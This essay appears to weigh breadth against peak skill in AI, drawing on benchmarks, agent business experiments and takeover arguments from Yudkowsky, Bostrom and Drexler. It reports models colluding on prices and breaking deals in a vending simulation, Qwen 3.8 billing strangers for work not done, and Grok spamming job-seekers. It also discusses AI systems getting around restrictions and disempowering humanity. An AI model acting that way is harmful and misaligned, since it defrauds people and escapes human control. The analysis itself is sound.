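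Giving a model a list of legal moves almost eliminates illegal ones, but it also spares the model from working out which moves are legal, which a player who knows where every piece stands can do without help. jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, attributes weak play to models losing track of the board. Claude, one of those models, wrote the post's summary of the evidence.

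These ratings describe models from 2025, and the models of late 2026 may play much better. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Kaggle chess ranking, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). By then, Kaggle had added poker and Werewolf (a game of bluffing and alliances), neither of which Stockfish can play.

### When a model calls a chess engine

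A language model that can run software can play chess by passing each position to Stockfish and copying the engine's move. If intelligence is prediction and steering, the model and the engine together count as a system that plays chess at Stockfish's level.

Dividing the credit between a model and the chess engine it calls is harder. Suppose a model rated 1686 calls Stockfish and beats Carlsen. The model's expected score without the engine would be about 1/625, so relative to the model playing alone, the engine contributed 9.3 bits of steering. But Stockfish plays only if something starts it, so relative to an engine that nobody has switched on, the model made the difference between a win and no game. Both calculations are correct, and the two contributions can't be treated as shares of one total.

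Using a chess engine does not show that a model is skilled at chess, but it can show breadth, depending on how much the model works out for itself. If the model recognises that a chess engine would help, without being told that such engines exist, and then finds and installs one, it combines knowledge from several domains. AlphaGo could not have worked out how to use a tool such as a telephone in this way. If an engineer has already connected the engine and told the model to use it, the model shows little more than an ability to follow instructions.

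Some models now write the tools they use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did this in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. In one maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no code interpreter. That is the right way to compare the model with those people. But Astra's tools are much better evidence of its own ability than a ready-made chess engine like Stockfish would be, since Astra had to understand the game to write them.

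### Fetching the milk

An old illustration of narrowness is that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but could not fetch a carton of milk. A personal agent can now order one. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). To order milk, an agent has to find a shop, choose a product, give the right address and pay, but it doesn't need a separate program written for buying milk.

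Language models can control some robots, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built up its collection of robot skills, but an agent that has only a browser and an email account depends on other people and machines for every physical step. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Gemini-based agent called Mona that began managing a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Mona hired staff and ordered supplies, but people did the catering and received its instructions through a messaging service.

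The evaluation organisation METR compared AI progress across domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It measured each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and defined a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer visually. A model with a 100-minute horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes on those tasks.

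Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for programming. If both double every four months, computer use lags programming by 21 to 27 months. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR warned that its estimates for individual benchmarks were noisy, and models have improved a great deal since. The driving figures also come from a separate system, so they show progress in a field rather than the range of one model's abilities.

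### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small-scale version of the ability AlphaGo most lacked, which is to learn new representations and find new kinds of action. At each step, a system receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or what counts as success. It has to learn these things by experimenting.

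To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who failed makes the baseline somewhat stricter than a typical person's performance. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

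In spring 2026, the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often recognized an action's local effect but misunderstood how the game worked. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. By November, three companies had models that scored above 97%.

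Those later scores depend on the harness that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while a "provider adapter" also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. The table combines figures from ARC Prize with the results published on 4 December, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
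|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The second figure for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness but gives adapter scores for the other three models.)

The ranking changes with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard one, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter that contains no knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Models there lost their reasoning after every move, which would handicap a person too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

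Other harnesses contribute more. Zeng and colleagues built one that directs a model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. The model's weights were the same in both cases, but the harness gave it a method of investigation that people had devised. The Decoder reports that Chollet, who created the benchmark, rejects harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

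With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, which recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Astra did better than the people in these games by Chollet's standard of how much experience a learner needs.

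Some current models are very good at finding the rule behind a few examples but almost unable to discover a rule by acting. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the first benchmark and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize does not consider its own test proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. They are also more predictable than customers, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

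### Running a business

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model chooses stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refunds, and its score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat, and some deliveries fail. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates from the simulation's rules, rather than from a human player's result, that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

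Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version of the simulation with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The $63,000 estimate is not a fair target for this version because competition lowers what any one machine can earn.

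Andon Labs has also tested models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses from their own ideas. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser, email and a way to take payments, and people were not allowed to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all fifteen lost money.

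| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent little. A model that did nothing would have beaten all three. If doing nothing is the baseline and profit is the goal, each business gets zero bits of optimisation power, because doing nothing was certain to produce an outcome at least as good. Yet Claude found several paying customers in three days and so did more of what a business needs than Astra did, a difference that profit over such a short period measures poorly.

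The losses also don't show that the models did worse than people would have, because Andon Labs set no human baseline. Few people could come up with five business ideas, launch them with $1,000 each and make a profit by the fourth day.

AI models told to make money have done things that a competent person would know don't build a business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers voided all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam. Almost every model spent most of its time asleep, and Muse chose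 to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

The Stockholm café has a longer record. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But within about a month, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, and the café had made only $5,700 in sales. Setup costs explain some of the loss. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. Mona ran on a model from spring 2026, and newer models may remember their orders better.

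### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In mathematics, the same kind of system has surpassed every human expert on some of the hardest problems. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

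*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Writing proofs is a task of the first kind, and ordering the café's bread is one of the second. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he similarly predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

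One likely cause is training, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check millions of attempts with little computation. A business's bank balance is also a definite result that anyone can check, but it arrives slowly, depends on what customers and rivals do, and seldom shows which decision was the mistake. So how quickly and easily a system can learn from its attempts matters more than whether a correct answer exists. Ngo argues that nobody can simulate a chief executive's work billions of times for training, and the same is true of running a café.

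The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar and come without instructions, yet the best models' scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about half a year. Unfamiliarity alone evidently no longer stops these models. But the games have clear endings and fixed rules, and a system can try an action and see the effect immediately, so the test mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because scores on checkable tasks are rising fast but open-ended work has few scores to compare them with. Performance on open-ended tasks could be improving steadily without anyone being able to show it. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones, but its designers will still need a way to recognise good new ideas.

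### General, with an uneven profile

The leading models are no longer narrow. A single model can now play chess at an amateur level, prove theorems, learn new games in fewer moves than most people and find customers for a business, which makes it far broader than AlphaZero or Gato. It also meets the requirement Chollet added, because it can learn at least some things its developers did not prepare it for.

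Current AI systems are best described as general with an uneven profile. "General" is correct as a statement of degree, but by itself it suggests more consistency than the results show. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, yet it scored under 8% on games that ordinary people can play. People have uneven abilities too, but a mathematician who could solve that conjecture would not need special software to get past the first level of these games. This unevenness is part of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

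An uneven profile also explains why broad rankings disagree. Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked GPT-6 Astra first of 268 models. Artificial Analysis, which tests a different mixture of knowledge, coding and reading, gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) presents these results as two different accounts of the model. Both can be accurate if Astra improved a lot in some domains and little in others.

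At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed listeners to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on the term "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not show human-level ability across the full range of real life. Another weakness of that evidence is that the most impressive results come from different models, with different tools and amounts of computing power. OpenAI's models proved one conjecture, Claude helped to prove another, and a third company's model ordered the gloves. Breadth is a property of a single system, and no published test has put one model, in one fixed configuration, through all of these tasks.

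The tests also provide little evidence about lasting learning. A model can master a new game within a session because its notes and reasoning are still available, but 77 hours is too short to show whether it could run a café for five years and be better at it in the fifth year than in the first. No one yet knows how far these models fall short of people at running a business, either. Finding out would require giving a few hundred members of the public the same $1,000, accounts and rules as the models, much as ARC Prize had members of the public play its games.

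## Whether breadth matters more than peak skill

Breadth can matter for what the word "intelligence" means, for how useful a system is, or for how much power it has over events. Yudkowsky made breadth part of the word's meaning by stipulating that intelligence is cross-domain. His definition excludes Deep Blue, but we can't infer from it what Deep Blue or any other system can bring about.

Whether breadth matters more than peak skill depends on the job. A meteorologist tracking a hurricane wants the model that forecasts hurricanes best, even if it can do nothing else. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* (2025), which opposes building general AI, extends this point to much of science. Aguirre argues that physics already has nuclear physicists, so it needs powerful tools for them rather than an artificial colleague. He admits that narrow tools may have weaknesses that others can exploit,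 and notes that many designs lie between totally narrow and fully general. By contrast, a café owner looking for a manager would gain little from a system that ordered bread superbly but couldn't hire anyone.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, judges general intelligence by how long the species that have it survive, and finds its value unproven. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which may be the only species whose way of life threatens its own existence. The comparison is uneven because it compares a whole group of species with a single one. The disputed claim is also about power over events, and a horseshoe crab survives without steering, since it doesn't choose among possible futures. But power over events includes the power to ruin oneself, so breadth may not be good to have even if it brings power.

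### Winning from outside the domain

Yudkowsky argues for breadth using contests in which only one side can act outside the domain. Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of moves a second and beat Kasparov at chess. If the rules had allowed any means of winning, Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen the kick or responded to it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise says that Stockfish beats any human who tries anything "short of turning Stockfish off".

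A tiger reacts to more kinds of events than a chess program does. It follows people who run, and if they climb a tree, it waits underneath. But it has no defence against someone who comes back with a tank or leaves out poisoned meat, because neither belongs to the domain it evolved to deal with.

An asteroid heading for Earth has far more energy than a tiger, but it doesn't steer, so it wouldn't correct its course if something deflected it. Yudkowsky says that with enough warning, a can of black paint would work as well as a nuclear weapon for deflecting it. The dark surface would absorb more sunlight and give off more heat, and the tiny push from this could shift the asteroid's path over many years.

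The reasoning behind these examples has four steps:

1. Real outcomes depend on causes in many domains.
2. A system can use a cause, or guard against it, only if it can model the cause and act on it, or can learn to.
3. An opponent who understands more domains can therefore find causes that the narrower system cannot guard against.
4. Acting on one of these causes can be cheap, and can undo everything the narrower system has achieved in its own domain.

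Yudkowsky adds that one bit of optimisation is enough to flip a switch that a narrower opponent can't flip back. Suppose a chess machine would otherwise win 1,023 games out of 1,024. By Yudkowsky's measure, preventing its win is worth 10 bits, whether Kasparov plays brilliantly or switches the machine off. But choosing between the switch's two positions takes only one bit, which is enough because all the machine's skill depends on the switch.

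### What the argument takes for granted

In the real match, Kasparov stayed within the rules and lost. The rules and the people who enforced them kept the contest on the board, where peak skill decides the result. People also restrict many other contests, such as exams, auctions and lawsuits. In mathematics, nothing done outside the domain can make a false statement true. Breadth therefore isn't always an advantage. But a narrow system in a restricted contest relies on someone to enforce the restrictions, and enforcing them takes breadth, because a referee has to recognise bribery, hidden earpieces and new ways of cheating.

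People can also cover the domains that a narrow tool can't handle. Deep Blue could only play chess, but IBM's engineers could have tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. They think that slowness is an important human limitation but seldom matters outside games. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the part that requires it and keep control of the whole.

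A team like this combines human breadth with the tool's peak skill, but it could still lose to a system that was broader than people, or equally broad and much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a machine can do little better than defer to it. If the same became true in most domains, the person would add little breadth to the team.

A narrow opponent can also survive an attack that it doesn't understand. Doctors have treated infections with antibiotics since the 1940s, and bacteria have repeatedly evolved resistance without modelling doctors or drugs. Yudkowsky could reply that this resistance came from natural selection, which he considers broad but very inefficient. Still, the second step of the argument is too strong, because a population with enough variation can withstand causes that none of its members can model.

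The side with broader intelligence also needs time and resources. Yudkowsky concedes that a person thrown naked and unprepared into a tiger's pit may be in trouble. Similarly, a can of paint is useless against an asteroid that astronomers discover a week before impact.

Finally, breadth is of little use without competence. Suppose a plan has five steps, each in a different domain, and fails if any step fails. The table shows the chance of success for a system that is equally good at every step and knows one, five or twenty such plans.

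| Chance of success at each step | One plan | At least one of 5 plans | At least one of 20 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 3% | 15% | 47% |
| 70% | 17% | 60% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |

A specialist that is perfect at one step and hopeless at the other four never succeeds. But a system with a 10% chance at every step almost never succeeds either. It would need more than 60,000 plans to match a system that has 20 plans and a 50% chance at each step. The table also overstates the success rates of systems with many plans, because it is calculated as if the plans were independent and a failed one didn't alert the opponent.

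To turn breadth into power, a system needs reasonable skill in every domain its plans involve. Mona, an AI café manager, had more breadth than depth. It could hire staff but sometimes ordered the bread too late.

### A few domains that matter most

Most domains have little effect on the rest of the world. A system that mastered fifty board games would have little more influence on events than Stockfish. The strongest alternative to Yudkowsky's view is therefore that skill in a few domains matters more than breadth.

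In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that could give an AI system strategic power:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategic planning
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

Bostrom nevertheless thought generality mattered. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he expects specialised software to have many uses, but writes that "additional profound issues" arise only with machines general enough to replace people "across the board".

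Specialised systems could still do serious harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They also expect a period when AI can attack critical computer systems that nobody has secured yet.

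A malicious person already has human breadth and may lack only one specialised skill. A narrow system that supplied that skill could increase the person's power more than a broad but mediocre assistant would. This is an exception to the claim that breadth matters more. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive catastrophes caused by such misuse. They worry more about AI systems that stop being passive tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently.

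The usual reply is that the abilities on Bostrom's list are not narrow. Breaking into a company's network may require understanding its staff as well as its software, and persuasion depends on whatever the other person cares about. Bostrom thought giving a machine any one of the six abilities would probably be as hard as building general intelligence. But he could imagine a specialised engineering system that excelled at technology research and lacked the other five.

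Some people once made a similar prediction about Go and were wrong. The reply is convincing for strategy and persuasion, where a relevant fact can come from any subject. It is weaker for tasks such as predicting protein shapes, where AlphaFold, a specialised system, made large gains.

Extreme skill in a key domain may also bring less advantage than it does in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both, because the remaining errors come from chance. They also criticise a study in which AI models tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so the result is weak evidence on whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

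### Skill at AI research

A system good only at AI research might build systems that are good at everything else. Bostrom argued that a system able to improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five on his list. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces systems better at AI research, and reach substantially superhuman ability within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

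A research system that could train models for unfamiliar domains without the engineers AlphaZero needed would already be broad, and its peak skill would matter so much because it produced that breadth.

AI research also requires several skills, including mathematics, programming, knowledge of computer hardware and the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. A system that could write excellent training code but not judge an ambiguous result would still need people to direct it.

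Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that automation would probably take over AI development gradually, without a single moment at which AI began to improve itself. They noted that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and that the field has a history of crowding around popular ideas and neglecting others, such as neural networks, which it neglected for decades. They also cite a study of 241 academic fields, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. An AI that does research might not follow these fashions, or it might learn them from the papers it was trained on.

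They accept that self-improvement could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but they would still expect the effects on the world to be slow, because people have to develop applications and organisations have to adopt them.

### Many specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) agrees that AI could automate AI research but denies that this requires a general agent. He imagines a collection of AI services that perform limited tasks, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. Some would develop new services, so the collection could expand to meet any demand.

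This proposal depends on separating learning from competence. People learn by acting, so the person who learns a skill is also the one who uses it. AI developers can instead pool the experience of many systems, such as the millions of miles that self-driving cars might cover in a day, and train a finished product that learns nothing further. A translation service might contain extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but use it only to translate.

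Drexler argues that optimising a system strongly for one task tends to limit what else it can do. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers.

He also argues that a collection of very capable services need not behave like one agent with one goal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that it must. A service that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices, so it meets the theorem's conditions whatever it does. Several rational agents with different goals need not maximise anything together, especially if some compete for work and others criticise their proposals.

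Drexler's collection of services would be extremely broad as a whole. His argument therefore shows that a collection of systems and the people who use them can have breadth that no single agent has, rather than that peak skill matters more than breadth.

Someone still has to combine the services. Planning to phone Lee Sedol at night, for example, requires seeing that telephones and sleep can affect a Go match. Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions with AI advice, since the stakes are high and speed matters less. He accepts that competition may push them to hand over tactical decisions, where quick reactions help. A single broad agent would have its greatest advantage in tasks that require combining knowledge from many domains quickly.

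Developers have since trained single models on many domains and used them as agents, so breadth now exists within individual systems too. Drexler expected people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he didn't consider his alternative safe by default. He warned that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous general agents and addictive products. Groups of services might also begin to behave like agents without anyone intending it.

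### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of Patel's objection about Stalin. They argue that the important question about AI is not intelligence but power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but only modern people can change the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. Other sceptics add that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

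Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* that the tools came from minds too. He mocks people who say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", or who treat charisma as if it came from the kidneys. A parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, makes a similar point. Gods who sponsor different species are competing to dominate the Earth, and the god of early humans announces he has almost won. The others point out that his species has no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god adds that no animal can think its way into orbit, because its body doesn't produce rocket fuel.

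The two accounts are compatible. Breadth allowed people to build rockets, but only after they had accumulated knowledge over many generations. Breadth is therefore a cause of power, not the same thing as power, and how quickly it leads there depends on what a system starts with. An AI system trained on the written record starts with much of the knowledge that early humans lacked, so it need not take as long as they did. But it doesn't automatically have money, legal authority or people who trust it.

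Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many inventors like him, and together they helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone. A commenter replies that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This reply also relies on breadth, since the AI's power would come from combining abilities that people rarely have together.

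Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing and want to stop them from turning into power. They suggest giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and adding fail-safes. These measures should work better on narrow systems than on broad ones. Stockfish will never look for a way around a restriction, but a system that understands passwords, people and money might find one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* denies that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

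### Whether the definition assumes its conclusion

A review in Reason accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand". It argues that if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, which makes their warning a tautology. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering also requires feedback, memory, means of acting and persistent goals.

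Defining intelligence as prediction and steering does not assume that AI will kill everyone. Stockfish steers, according to the definition, but it threatens nobody. To conclude that a system will kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that developers will build systems that steer well in many domains, that those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop them. Any of these claims could be false, however intelligence is defined. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that "words are just words", and replacing "intelligence" with "prediction and steering" would not change the argument.

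The review warns that the definition makes it easy to call a model intelligent because it predicts well, and then to assume without separate evidence that it also steers well. In today's AI agents, developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for successful actions, and the models themselves choose which tools to write and which supplies to order. Reason is therefore wrong about these agents when it contends that language models only predict, and that the parts of agents that set goals and plan rely on traditional, interpretable software.

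Reason makes a stronger argument when it says that an AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to what it does. Markets predict and steer, and no one fully understands them, yet they have produced prosperity rather than catastrophe. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because markets get their aims from the people who trade in them. But it does expose a weakness in the examples of the table and the tiger. Human society is a broad opponent, because people with different skills watch over many domains, though an attacker needs only one unguarded gap.

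The review also argues that some complex processes cannot be predicted efficiently, even by a superintelligence. That limit is real, but steering often doesn't require detailed prediction. Engineers can dam a river without predicting every eddy, and Stockfish can beat people without predicting their exact moves.

### How the proposed agreements treat narrow systems

If breadth is what makes AI dangerous, governments should restrict broad systems and leave most narrow ones alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals try to do this, but their rules measure computing power rather than breadth. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the book's supplement, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that, the draft limits how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

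| Operations in the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report to an international agency before starting; the agency may monitor, pause or refuse the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

A lower limit of 10²³ applies to further training of an existing model. The agency's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, propose a similar agreement meant to prevent more capable general models while allowing safe narrow ones and continued use of current AI applications. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) shows that the institute was still promoting the agreement in May 2026.

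Computing power is an imperfect guide to breadth. *Keep The Future Human* points out that some superhuman narrow systems use much less computation than general ones, so the proposed limits on computation would leave many of them unrestricted. But the limits would also fail to restrict a small biology model that was dangerous in the wrong hands. These proposals mainly address the danger from broad systems and offer less protection against narrow tools in high-stakes domains.

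The limits on research would affect narrow systems more. The draft treaty restricts improvements to the methods behind the most advanced models, new approaches beyond machine learning, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Many of these advances would also help people who build narrow systems.

Scher and colleagues consider such restrictions necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²² after a little over four years, and its developers would no longer have to report it. The researchers hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

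Reason's review is right that the book's policy would hinder more than general AI. A company with a promising medical model might have to wait for an international vote before training a larger version, and could not freely use a better training method if the agency had banned research into it. But the review, which calls the policy "astoundingly casual authoritarianism," overstates it by describing it as a complete ban on research into a general-purpose technology. The draft treaty leaves small training runs alone and allows exceptions for larger ones.
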